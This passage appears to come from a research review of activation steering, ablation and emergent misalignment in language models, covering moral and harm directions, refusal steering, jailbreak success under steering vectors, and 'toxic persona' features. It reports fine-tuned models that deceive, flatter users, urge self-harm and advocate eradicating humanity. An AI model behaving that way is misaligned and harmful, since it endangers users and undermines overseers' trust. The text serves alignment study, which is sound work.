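Steering and ablation also differ in how they affect harmless texts. Adding 3 to the first number shifts the activation for a cake recipe as far as the activation for a threat, so steering strongly enough to affect every kind of harm will tend to affect harmless texts too. Ablation changes an activation only by the amount of harm in it, so it leaves the recipe's activation unchanged.

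### When the children share only a quarter

In the example, violence and fraud share 80% of their squared length. Reblitz-Richardson's six moral foundations share about 26% in the middle layers of OLMo-2 1B. Suppose each child vector is scaled to length 1 and the later layers read each child along its whole direction, including both the general and specific parts. The reading is 1 before any edit. If the shared fraction is s, ablating the parent lowers the reading to 1 − s, and a push of length 1 along the parent changes it by √s, the cosine between child and parent.

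| Shared fraction | Reading after ablating the parent | Change from a push of length 1 along the parent | Push needed to bring the reading to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.96 |

At 0.26, ablating a general moral direction would leave about three quarters of the reading for care, loyalty and the other child concepts. Steering can remove more, but it overshoots. To cancel care entirely, an editor would have to push against the general direction by nearly twice the length of the care vector. That would move the activation on that axis from 0.51 to −1.45, almost three times as far from zero on the opposite side, where the model's behaviour is hard to predict.

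The same arithmetic gives the side effects of a narrower edit. A push of length 1 along the loyalty vector changes the reading for care by 0.26. A push of the same length along the general direction therefore changes that reading about half as much as a push along care itself, and about twice as much as a push along a sibling concept.

### Removing a general direction leaves the specific ones

The best test of what survives ablation concerns truth. For *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues collected true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The ethical statements describe acceptable and unacceptable conduct, such as "I told the jury the correct information". They added examples of lying, including cases where a model changes its answer to agree with the user.

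They trained a probe on all the types together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until they had removed several general directions. They then removed directions that only some of the types shared. Finally, they trained probes on one type at a time, which were still accurate on their own type but fell to nearly 50%, the level of guessing, on the others. Llama-3.3-70B thus has directions for truth in general, in some domains and in a single domain, and probes can still find the specific ones after the general ones are removed.

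Steering along the general direction also worked poorly. In Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues steered along one general direction and along directions specific to single datasets, then measured how much the model preferred the correct answer to a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. On average, the specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5%, and the general direction lowered them by about 7%. They suggest that a probe can build a general direction by combining specific ones that the model uses, even if the model doesn't use the combination. The row with weights (0, 2, 2) in the refusal table is an example of this.

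The test favored the specific directions, because most of them came from factual data and all the questions were factual. The general direction mixed facts with flattery of the user, and the direction specific to flattery lowered accuracy even more than the general one did. The effects were small, and the experiment did not test whether the general direction changed the model's judgment of ethical statements.

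### Testing a vector against its rival

For moral reasoning, the most careful test of what an edit reaches comes from Xu and Sun. Researchers usually compare a steering vector with no edit or with a random vector. Such a comparison can show that a "Kantian" vector does something, but it can't show whether the vector promotes Kantian reasoning or moral reasoning of any kind. Xu and Sun's competing-target test adds a comparison with the vector for a rival theory, built in the same way. It has four steps:

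1. Build each theory's vector from the average change that an instruction defining the theory causes, here at layer 20 of 32.
2. Add each vector while the model answers dilemmas that played no part in building it.
3. Score every answer for both theories from 0 to 1. The scorer, another language model, gives up to two points each for the standard used, its application to the case and the support it gives the conclusion.
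4. Compare a theory's score under its own vector with its score under the rival's vector.

If K and U are the Kantian and utilitarian scores, and v_K and v_U the two vectors, the result is the specificity:

specificity = ½ [K(v_K) − K(v_U) + U(v_U) − U(v_K)].

Xu and Sun set the smallest useful effect at 1/12, or half a point on the six-point scale. They then used an equivalence test to check whether the upper confidence bound was below this margin. A bound below the margin is evidence that any specific effect is too small to matter, which is a stronger result than failing to find one.

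In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. OLMo-3-7B's ordinary answer scored 0.83 for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. When the instruction asked for Kantian reasoning, the scores were 1.00 for Kantian and 0 for utilitarian. Adding either vector instead left both scores at 0.83.

The pattern held across 32 dilemmas. The table shows results for vectors computed as plain averages, at the larger of the main experiment's two strengths. Selectivity is the change in a theory's own score minus the change in its rival's, so it can be compared with specificity.

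| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of an instruction that names the theory | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Specificity of the vectors | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Upper bound on the specificity (margin 0.083) | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Word-for-word identical answers under the two vectors | 5% | 8% | 33% |

Part of this agreement comes from weak steering. In 14 of the 15 cases that Xu and Sun checked, the vectors changed the two scores by less than 1/12 in total, and most of the identical answers in Qwen were the answers it gave without any edit. Any two vectors with so little effect will look interchangeable, so the results at higher strengths are more informative. Xu and Sun repeated the test with vectors at their natural length, which is the size of the change that the instruction itself causes, and at twice that length. Only OLMo's pairs reached the margin.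 Even there, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, and the only difference was that the Kantian vector lowered it more.

The sample is small. The first panel had eight dilemmas, and two later panels added eight and sixteen for a single setting, so the tests at higher strengths used only eight dilemmas. Scores from two models for how Kantian an answer was correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.34), but they led to the same conclusion about specificity for every setting the second model scored in the main experiment.

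### What the shared part controls

Only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length is specific to its theory, so the failure is about what we would expect from the geometry. Under a simple linear model, such a vector should have about a quarter (√0.05 to √0.08) of the theory-specific effect of an equally long vector along the specific part alone.

Xu and Sun checked this explanation with their optimistic and pessimistic tone vectors, which have a cosine of 0.2 to 0.5, so that 25% to 40% of each is specific to its tone. These are the specificities at twice the natural length:

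| Pair of vectors | Cosine | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian and utilitarian | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Optimistic and pessimistic | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The method can therefore separate concepts whose vectors differ enough. But two pairs are too few to establish a trend, and tone may be easier to steer than an argument, since a model can change its tone by changing a few adjectives.

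In Park and colleagues' theory, adding the parent concept's vector does not change the balance among its children. Xu and Sun tested this by adding only the average of the Kantian and utilitarian vectors. This moved answers toward Kantian reasoning in all three models, by a seventh to a third as much as an instruction did. Most of that may be a general effect of disturbing the model, since a random vector of the same length moved answers the same way about a tenth as much as the instruction did, mainly by lowering the utilitarian score. In OLMo, though, the average clearly had a larger effect than the random vector, so it does not quite behave as the theory says a parent should.

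It's also doubtful that this parent is ethics. The steering results fit Xu and Sun's reading of it as a request to apply some framework. A vector from a non-moral paragraph as long as the definitions left both scores unchanged, while vectors from instructions that only named a theory had much the same effect as those from full definitions. The scores rate the reasoning in an answer, not its verdict, so they couldn't show whether the edit also changed what the model approves of. The endorsement subspace, which concerns approval, is a better candidate for a general ethical value, but it has several dimensions.

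An editor could try skipping the parent and pushing along the part that distinguishes the theories. At its natural length, this push recovered about a tenth of the selectivity of an instruction, no more than a random vector did. At four times that length, it recovered 19% to 43%, compared with at most 13% for a random vector. At eight times the natural length, it recovered just under half in Llama and Qwen but damaged the answers too much to be useful, and OLMo's answers ran on until they hit the length limit.

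The choice of direction is probably not the problem. Xu and Sun also computed, for each dilemma, the exact difference between the model's activations under the two instructions at the end of the prompt, and adding that difference worked no better. They then copied the last prompt token's activations at every layer from the instructed model. This reproduced the probabilities for the next word, but the full answer recovered at most a tenth of the instruction's selectivity. An instruction seems to work because the model can attend to its words at every step of the answer, and an edit at a single position doesn't supply those words. Edits to a parent concept are limited in the same way, because a general concept that the model repeatedly retrieves from the text can't be fully changed at one position.

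*Where Paths Split* steers along directions that distinguish utilitarianism from deontology. One of its measures is the probability of the word "utilitarianism" divided by the combined probability of "utilitarianism" and "deontology". An edit that doubled both probabilities would not change this ratio, so the measure can't detect an effect on the theories' parent concept.

### Side effects grow with the overlap

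The arithmetic for siblings makes a general prediction. If the later layers read concept j along the direction u_j, adding a push of length α along u_i changes that reading by

α (u_i · u_j) = α × the cosine between the two directions.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, tested this on 32 everyday scales, such as beautiful against ugly and soft against hard. They built a direction for each scale by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposite words. For each of 360 words, they then asked Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters which end of a scale they associated it with more. While a model processed the prompt, they pushed only that word's activations along the direction of a different scale. Pushing "piano" toward "beautiful", for example, should also make the model more likely to associate it with soft.

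Side effects were larger on scales whose directions had a higher cosine with the steered scale's direction, and negative on scales that pointed the opposite way. Both the side effects and the intended effects were much smaller in the larger model, the intended effects by a factor of about ten. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the larger model is harder to steer in general, and that its concepts are no more independent than the smaller model's.

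In this study, three axes accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the 32 scale directions in the small model and more than 33% in the large one, compared with about 9% if the directions had been perpendicular. The leading axis was close to good against bad. If "wrong" lies largely along this axis, as the earlier results on moral and non-moral judgments suggest, an edit that reached all the moral concepts would also change many concepts that aren't moral.

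Steering can have similar side effects on safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) steered models toward various behaviours, then measured how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safety training) succeeded. In Qwen models of several sizes, vectors strongly correlated with the refusal direction changed the success rate most. Steering in the opposite direction roughly reversed the effect, as the formula predicts.

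*One Axis, No Brake* (2026) studied a case in which an editor wants to change one sibling concept and keep the other. A model that is shown other models' answers may abandon a correct answer (harmful conformity) or fix a wrong one (useful correction). In a pilot with a small Qwen model, the directions for these two kinds of change had a cosine similarity of 0.585. Some settings affected harmful conformity more than useful correction, but they also cut useful corrections by 13 to 31 percentage points.

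The ordinary cosine may be too crude for precise predictions. Ying and colleagues tried to predict how well a probe trained on one kind of truth would work on another. The cosine between the two probes explained 56% of the variation in performance, while a version that weights each axis by how much the activations vary along it explained 98%. Fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions in their data carried most of the variation in the activations, and the rest added noise to the angle. This correction may not carry over to editing, because a steering vector can push an activation along axes where activations from ordinary text never vary.

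### One harm vector, seven kinds of harm

The closest thing to a coverage test for harm is the evaluation of a defence method in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave three chat models 200 harmful requests from each of seven categories, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each response was safe. One baseline, contrastive activation addition (CAA), adds the same vector to the activations for every request. Another, SafeSteer, uses a separate vector for each category, and the researchers supply each request's category. The table shows the percentage of safe responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. We computed the change in odds from the percentages.

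| Category | No edit | CAA | Odds of a safe response multiplied by | SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 77.0 | 94.0 | 4.7 | 90.5 |
| Violence | 60.5 | 85.5 | 3.8 | 76.0 |
| Financial crime | 62.5 | 86.5 | 3.8 | 79.0 |
| Drugs | 60.5 | 85.0 | 3.7 | 71.5 |
| Hate | 71.5 | 79.0 | 1.5 | 91.0 |
| Self-harm | 86.5 | 89.5 | 1.3 | 89.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.5 | 90.5 | 1.2 | 75.5 |

The fixed vector made responses safer in every category. It multiplied the odds of a safe response by about 4 in four categories, and by 1.5 or less in the other three. Odds are a fairer measure than percentages here, because a category that starts near 90% safe has little room to improve. Hate started lower than privacy and gained much less, so a lack of room to improve doesn't explain its small gain. With 200 requests per category, the gap between hate and violence is also unlikely to be due to chance.

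If CAA's vector came from examples pooled across the categories, as is common for such a baseline, this result would be an example of partial coverage. The model's handling of hate would depend less on what the harms share, which fits with hate's own vector working much better. But SafeSteer, which uses each category's own vector, did worse than CAA on the other six categories and made responses to sexual content less safe than they were with no edit. SafeSteer is also designed to give safe answers without outright refusals, so the two methods differ in more than how general their vectors are.

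A variant of the researchers' own method, CAM-Steer, allows a cleaner comparison. The full method estimates how strongly a request resembles each of seven categories, blends their directions accordingly and rotates the activation toward the blend. The variant pools all the examples into one detector and one direction. In Llama, the share of safe responses rose from 72.4% without an edit to 87.9% with the single direction and 92.7% with the full method, so the general edit achieved about three quarters of the full method's gain. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 86.4%, 88.0% and 93.8%, so the general edit achieved only about a fifth.

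The single direction's weaker result in Qwen may be due more to its detector than to the direction itself. In another variant, Wang and colleagues gave all seven directions equal weight for every request, in effect making them one general direction, but still used the category scores to decide whether and how far to rotate. This variant reached 91.9% in Qwen and 90.1% in Llama, most of the way to the full method's results. A general direction may therefore work reasonably well on many kinds of harm if a more specific signal decides how far to rotate. The paper reports both variants only as averages over the seven categories, which could hide a failure in one of them.

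Two further results fit the earlier arithmetic. CAA performed strongly in Llama but made the model too cautious. It scored 85% on a benchmark of safe prompts that can look dangerous, against 96% for CAM-Steer, as we'd expect from a push that also moves harmless texts. CAA's coverage was also partial on requests that combined several harms. Given a request that involved both suicide and firearms, the model began with crisis support and then disclosed weapon information that it should have withheld.

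Other studies of harm and refusal leave the same gap. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), which appears to be another version of Shah and colleagues' study of 55 harms, reports the effect of editing the dominant direction only as a total over 100 harmful prompts. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* edited child concepts instead. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, ablating the sparse-autoencoder features aligned with one category's direction mainly reduced refusals in that category. These category-specific features therefore affect refusal, so removing only a shared refusal component would probably leave some refusals in place.

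A strong edit can also give the false appearance of reaching every child concept. Joad and colleagues found that steering Gemma along any of their 11 refusal directions made it refuse nearly everything, but only at high strength. At moderate strength, the directions for safety and content policy raised refusals steeply, while those for incomplete or impossible requests raised them more gradually. Testing only at high strength would have hidden these differences.

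### How to measure coverage

No study appears to have edited a single general moral or harm direction and measured the effect on every specific concept beneath it, with controls. Existing tools would allow this experiment, which would start with a fixed list of child concepts, such as 12 kinds of harm. Each would need its own matched pairs of texts, because comparing them all with the same neutral texts could create a common direction. The list should also include things that resemble harm without being wrong, such as illness, bereavement and requests to "kill the lights", to show how far the edit reaches beyond moral concepts.

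When the experiment tests one of the 12 kinds of harm, the general direction should be the average of the other 11. An average that included the tested kind's own vector would overlap with it even if the harms had nothing in common. If a shared component makes up 26% of each child's squared length, each child has a cosine of about 0.45 with the average of the other 11.

For each child, the researchers would then compare two edits of equal length:

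coverage = effect of the general edit on the child / effect of the child's own edit.

If the later layers read each child along its whole direction, coverage should equal the cosine between the child and the estimated general direction, which is about 0.45 for every child in this example. Coverage near 1 would mean the behaviour depends almost entirely on the shared part, and coverage near 0 would mean the general edit misses the child. The baselines would be a sibling's vector and a random vector of the same length, much as in the competing-target test.

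Researchers should measure the effects as changes in log-odds at several edit strengths, because a high starting point or an overly strong edit can hide differences between child concepts. They would need to measure the model's judgment of the act separately from its willingness to help with it, since an edit may change only one of them. They would also need more than 200 prompts per child concept, because a safe-response rate of 80% from 200 prompts has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points.

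Evaluations should report the lowest coverage among the child concepts, because an average can hide a concept that the edit barely affects. In Llama, for example, CAA raised the share of safe responses by almost 15 percentage points on average but by only 2 for sexual content.

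## Does training on one narrow harm move a general direction?

Instead of editing the parent concept, researchers can train a model on one narrow harm and see whether related harmful behaviors change too. If writing insecure code and giving dangerous medical advice share a component, training that strengthens it through one should also affect the other. The parent in these experiments is the model's own tendency to act harmfully.

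Betley and colleagues ran the first such test in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which later appeared in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python and the assistant supplies code with security holes. The trained model behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it told users to electrocute themselves and advocated the eradication of humanity.

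Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The lower figure better indicates how far the misalignment spread. When Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the code alone doesn't explain it.

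### The same shift from different faults

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) repeated the experiment with wrong answers in eight other domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on any of the sets of wrong answers, but not after training on the matching correct answers. Rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers had a similar effect, although a reward gives the model much less information than a worked example.

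In a 2025 study that Wang and colleagues summarise, Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a common direction behind such results. They subtracted a misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to an ordinary model made it misaligned, and ablating the vector made many differently trained models behave better. They also found vectors for specific kinds of misalignment, which is consistent with misalignment having a shared part and parts specific to each kind.

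Other researchers trained three versions of Qwen2.5-14B, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. Nadaf measured how closely the resulting shifts in the model agreed in direction. On an index where 1 means complete agreement, they scored 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the model.

The three faults also use some of the same attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on the same three kinds of advice and ranked 368 attention heads by how much each pushed the model toward its misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three faults. Some of this agreement may come from the texts used to compute the directions, since all three were computed from the same pairs of answers, written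 by the medical model. But the heads also partly substituted for one another. Copying their output from one trained model into another restored, on average, 59% to 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

### Features for misaligned characters

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what the common component represents. They steered GPT-4o along each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after training on wrong answers, and ten stood out. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts that ask a chatbot to play an unrestricted character. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the trained models. Its activity also perfectly separated the aligned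 models from the misaligned ones in every domain tested.

Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. The four features that steered misalignment most strongly were the toxic persona and three for sarcasm. The researchers found these four much more similar to each other than random features are, but not the same.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They selected 126 features by reading descriptions, and steering along 25 of them caused coherent misalignment. Steering along the most effective one, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on harmful advice. In the three models with reported figures, random features from the same pool averaged at most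 0.2% misaligned answers, though the selected features averaged only 2% to 5%.

### Why training does not stay narrow

Training on one narrow harm may affect related harms because their vectors share a parent. Suppose the vector for bad medical advice has length 1 and shared fraction s, and training has to raise the model's reading for that harm by 1. The shortest change that does this is a step of length 1 along the vector, which also raises the reading for every sibling by s.

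A narrow solution must not move the model along the common direction. If s is the fraction a child concept shares with the others, each unit of length along the child-specific part raises the child's reading by √(1 − s). Raising the reading by one unit therefore takes a narrow step of length 1/√(1 − s), compared with 1 for a step along the child's full direction. The narrow step is 1.16 if s is 0.26, as in the moral foundations, and 2.24 if s is 0.80. If training is biased toward small changes, it will be biased toward the solution that spreads, and more strongly the more the children share.

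There is some indirect evidence for such a preference. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) used a KL-divergence loss when looking for ways to fine-tune a model without causing broad misalignment. This loss measures how far one set of predicted probabilities departs from another, so it can penalise changes to a model's answers on unrelated questions. A model that needs such a penalty to stay narrow probably wouldn't do so by default. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule to look for a different solution to one narrow task, but found no strong run that both fitted the training data as well and behaved better on other questions.

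*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), by contrast, found that models mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned. In 71% of cases, stopping training early prevented the misalignment entirely while keeping an average of 93% of task performance. In GPT-4o, lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment. So ordinary training can reach a narrow solution, at least temporarily.

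The two accounts may be compatible, because the usual scoring hides small shifts. A judge model rates each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and an answer typically counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30. A shared component could therefore grow steadily from the start of training but produce answers that count as misaligned only later. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they mixed correct and incorrect training data. With 5% incorrect examples, the toxic persona feature was clearly more active, while the misalignment score was still zero.

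### How evenly the siblings move

Under Park and colleagues' theory, a change in the parent concept should move every child concept by the same amount. Domingues and colleagues tested eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 datasets. They excluded test questions from the same domain as the training dataset. The table shows the average change for three of the models, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate.

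| Behaviour | Ministral-3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Hallucination | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Discrimination | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Abusive content | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Dangerous content | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

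In Ministral and Llama, every behaviour became worse, as we'd expect if they share a parent, but the amounts differ greatly. In Gemma 4, almost the whole change is in deception. Some of this unevenness comes from the scale, because deception was already common before training, at 46% to 70%. A change of 0.43 from a starting rate of 60% multiplies the odds of deception by about 2.2, while a rise from 1% to 7% in a rare behaviour multiplies its odds by about 7. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its decline may be a loss of competence.

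Trained models that gave the same share of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions also differed in their mix of behaviours. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs matched in this way. In the median pair, at least one behaviour differed by 0.28, compared with 0.07 from random variation in the test questions. The eighth model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed, and Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method reached too little of its unusual architecture.

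*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) suggests that sibling concepts close to the training domain move more. After training on wrong career advice, OLMo 3 7B generally misbehaved most often on questions about safety and harm, which resemble the training data more, and less often on questions about personal relationships or its own worldview. Nadaf found that training on one fault can affect a second fault more than training on the second affects the first. Training on bad financial advice shifted the model's preference toward misaligned answers on medical questions by 51 units of log-probability, while training on bad medical advice shifted it by only 11 on financial questions. A single shared component would produce equal spread in both directions if the two kinds of training were equally strong.

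These results are consistent with a shared component that training on several different narrow harms can change, combined with components specific to each harm. They don't show whether the specific components are orthogonal to the shared one, as the theory of Park and colleagues requires.

### A moral concept, a character or lost safety training?

The shared component may be a malicious character rather than a moral concept. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, some of them malicious. Amplifying a malicious character makes the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, but it also makes the model more likely to say the other things that character would say. Some of the misaligned reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. On this reading, insecure code and bad medical advice are related because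 the same character might produce both, not because both are kinds of harm.

Betley and colleagues' security-course control supports this reading, because the code was the same and only the apparent intention changed. But its result may not hold in smaller models. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each version, the insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational version led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. He found a difference in the expected direction in the first training step, but it was only about 7% as large as the effect the two versions shared.

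*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation, that narrow training erodes the internal structures that keep a model aligned. If this were the full explanation, narrow training should have little effect on a model without safety training. But when Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Fine-tuning also changed refusal rates by at most six percentage points in the models that Domingues and colleagues tested, far less than it changed most other behaviours.

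*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, by Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), gives further evidence for two separate mechanisms. They found that deleting the weights a model needs to comply with harmful requests, about 0.001% of all its weights or less, made harmful answers much less common. Deleting weights found from requests for malware also affected hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so the component for complying with harmful requests covers several kinds of harm. But removing it did not prevent emergent misalignment, which depended on a different set of weights.

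*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep characters apart, instead of moving it toward a bad character. It proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving its answers as other characters. If the model still became malicious, the loss of that ability could not be the cause.

A change in the model's concept of wrongness should alter how it judges other people's acts, while a change in its character alone should not. The standard questions for emergent misalignment mostly elicit advice, opinions and wishes, so they do little to distinguish the two kinds of change.

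### What a repair leaves behind

If the narrow faults were nothing more than the shared component, reversing it would repair them all. The results depend on the method.

| Study | Change to the model | Broad misalignment | Narrow fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | train the insecure-code model on secure code | 0.1% left | insecure code becomes less common |
| Wang and colleagues | train the insecure-code model on correct health advice | 0.5% left | insecure code remains more common than after training on secure code |
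| Nadaf | remove a shared persona subspace throughout training | falls from 27.7% to 0% | disappears |
| Orgad and colleagues | delete the weights behind emergent misalignment before training | falls in every case tested | the model still learns it |

Nadaf extracted his subspace before any harmful training by giving the model identical answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recording how the activations differed. The narrow fault, bad medical advice, seemed to disappear in his experiment. This is weak evidence that the fault consists only of the general component, because he measured it with the same alignment score as the broad misbehaviour, and any edit that raised alignment everywhere would also make the fault seem to disappear. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the broad misalignment, which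 suggests that the trained model can produce it in other ways.

Other repairs were also incomplete. Haseeb and Tahir restored each model's five highest-ranked attention heads to their original behaviour. This reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for medical training, from 51% to 13% for financial training and from 42% to 11% for sports training. Restoring random heads had little effect. The test used only nine prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

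Vetter and colleagues steered models along features that harmful training had suppressed, such as one for the model's role as an assistant. In three of their models, this reduced misalignment from bad medical advice from 21–28% to under 3%. Misalignment from bad security advice was harder to reduce. In two models, subtracting the feature that caused the most misalignment when added did not reliably remove the misalignment. If that feature were a single parent direction, subtracting it should have done so.

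The comparison in GPT-4o is the most direct evidence that a narrow fault can outlast the general one. Retraining on correct health advice nearly eliminated the broad misbehaviour within 35 steps, but the model was still more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from another domain mainly suppresses the generalisation, while good data from the original domain also reverses the narrow fault.
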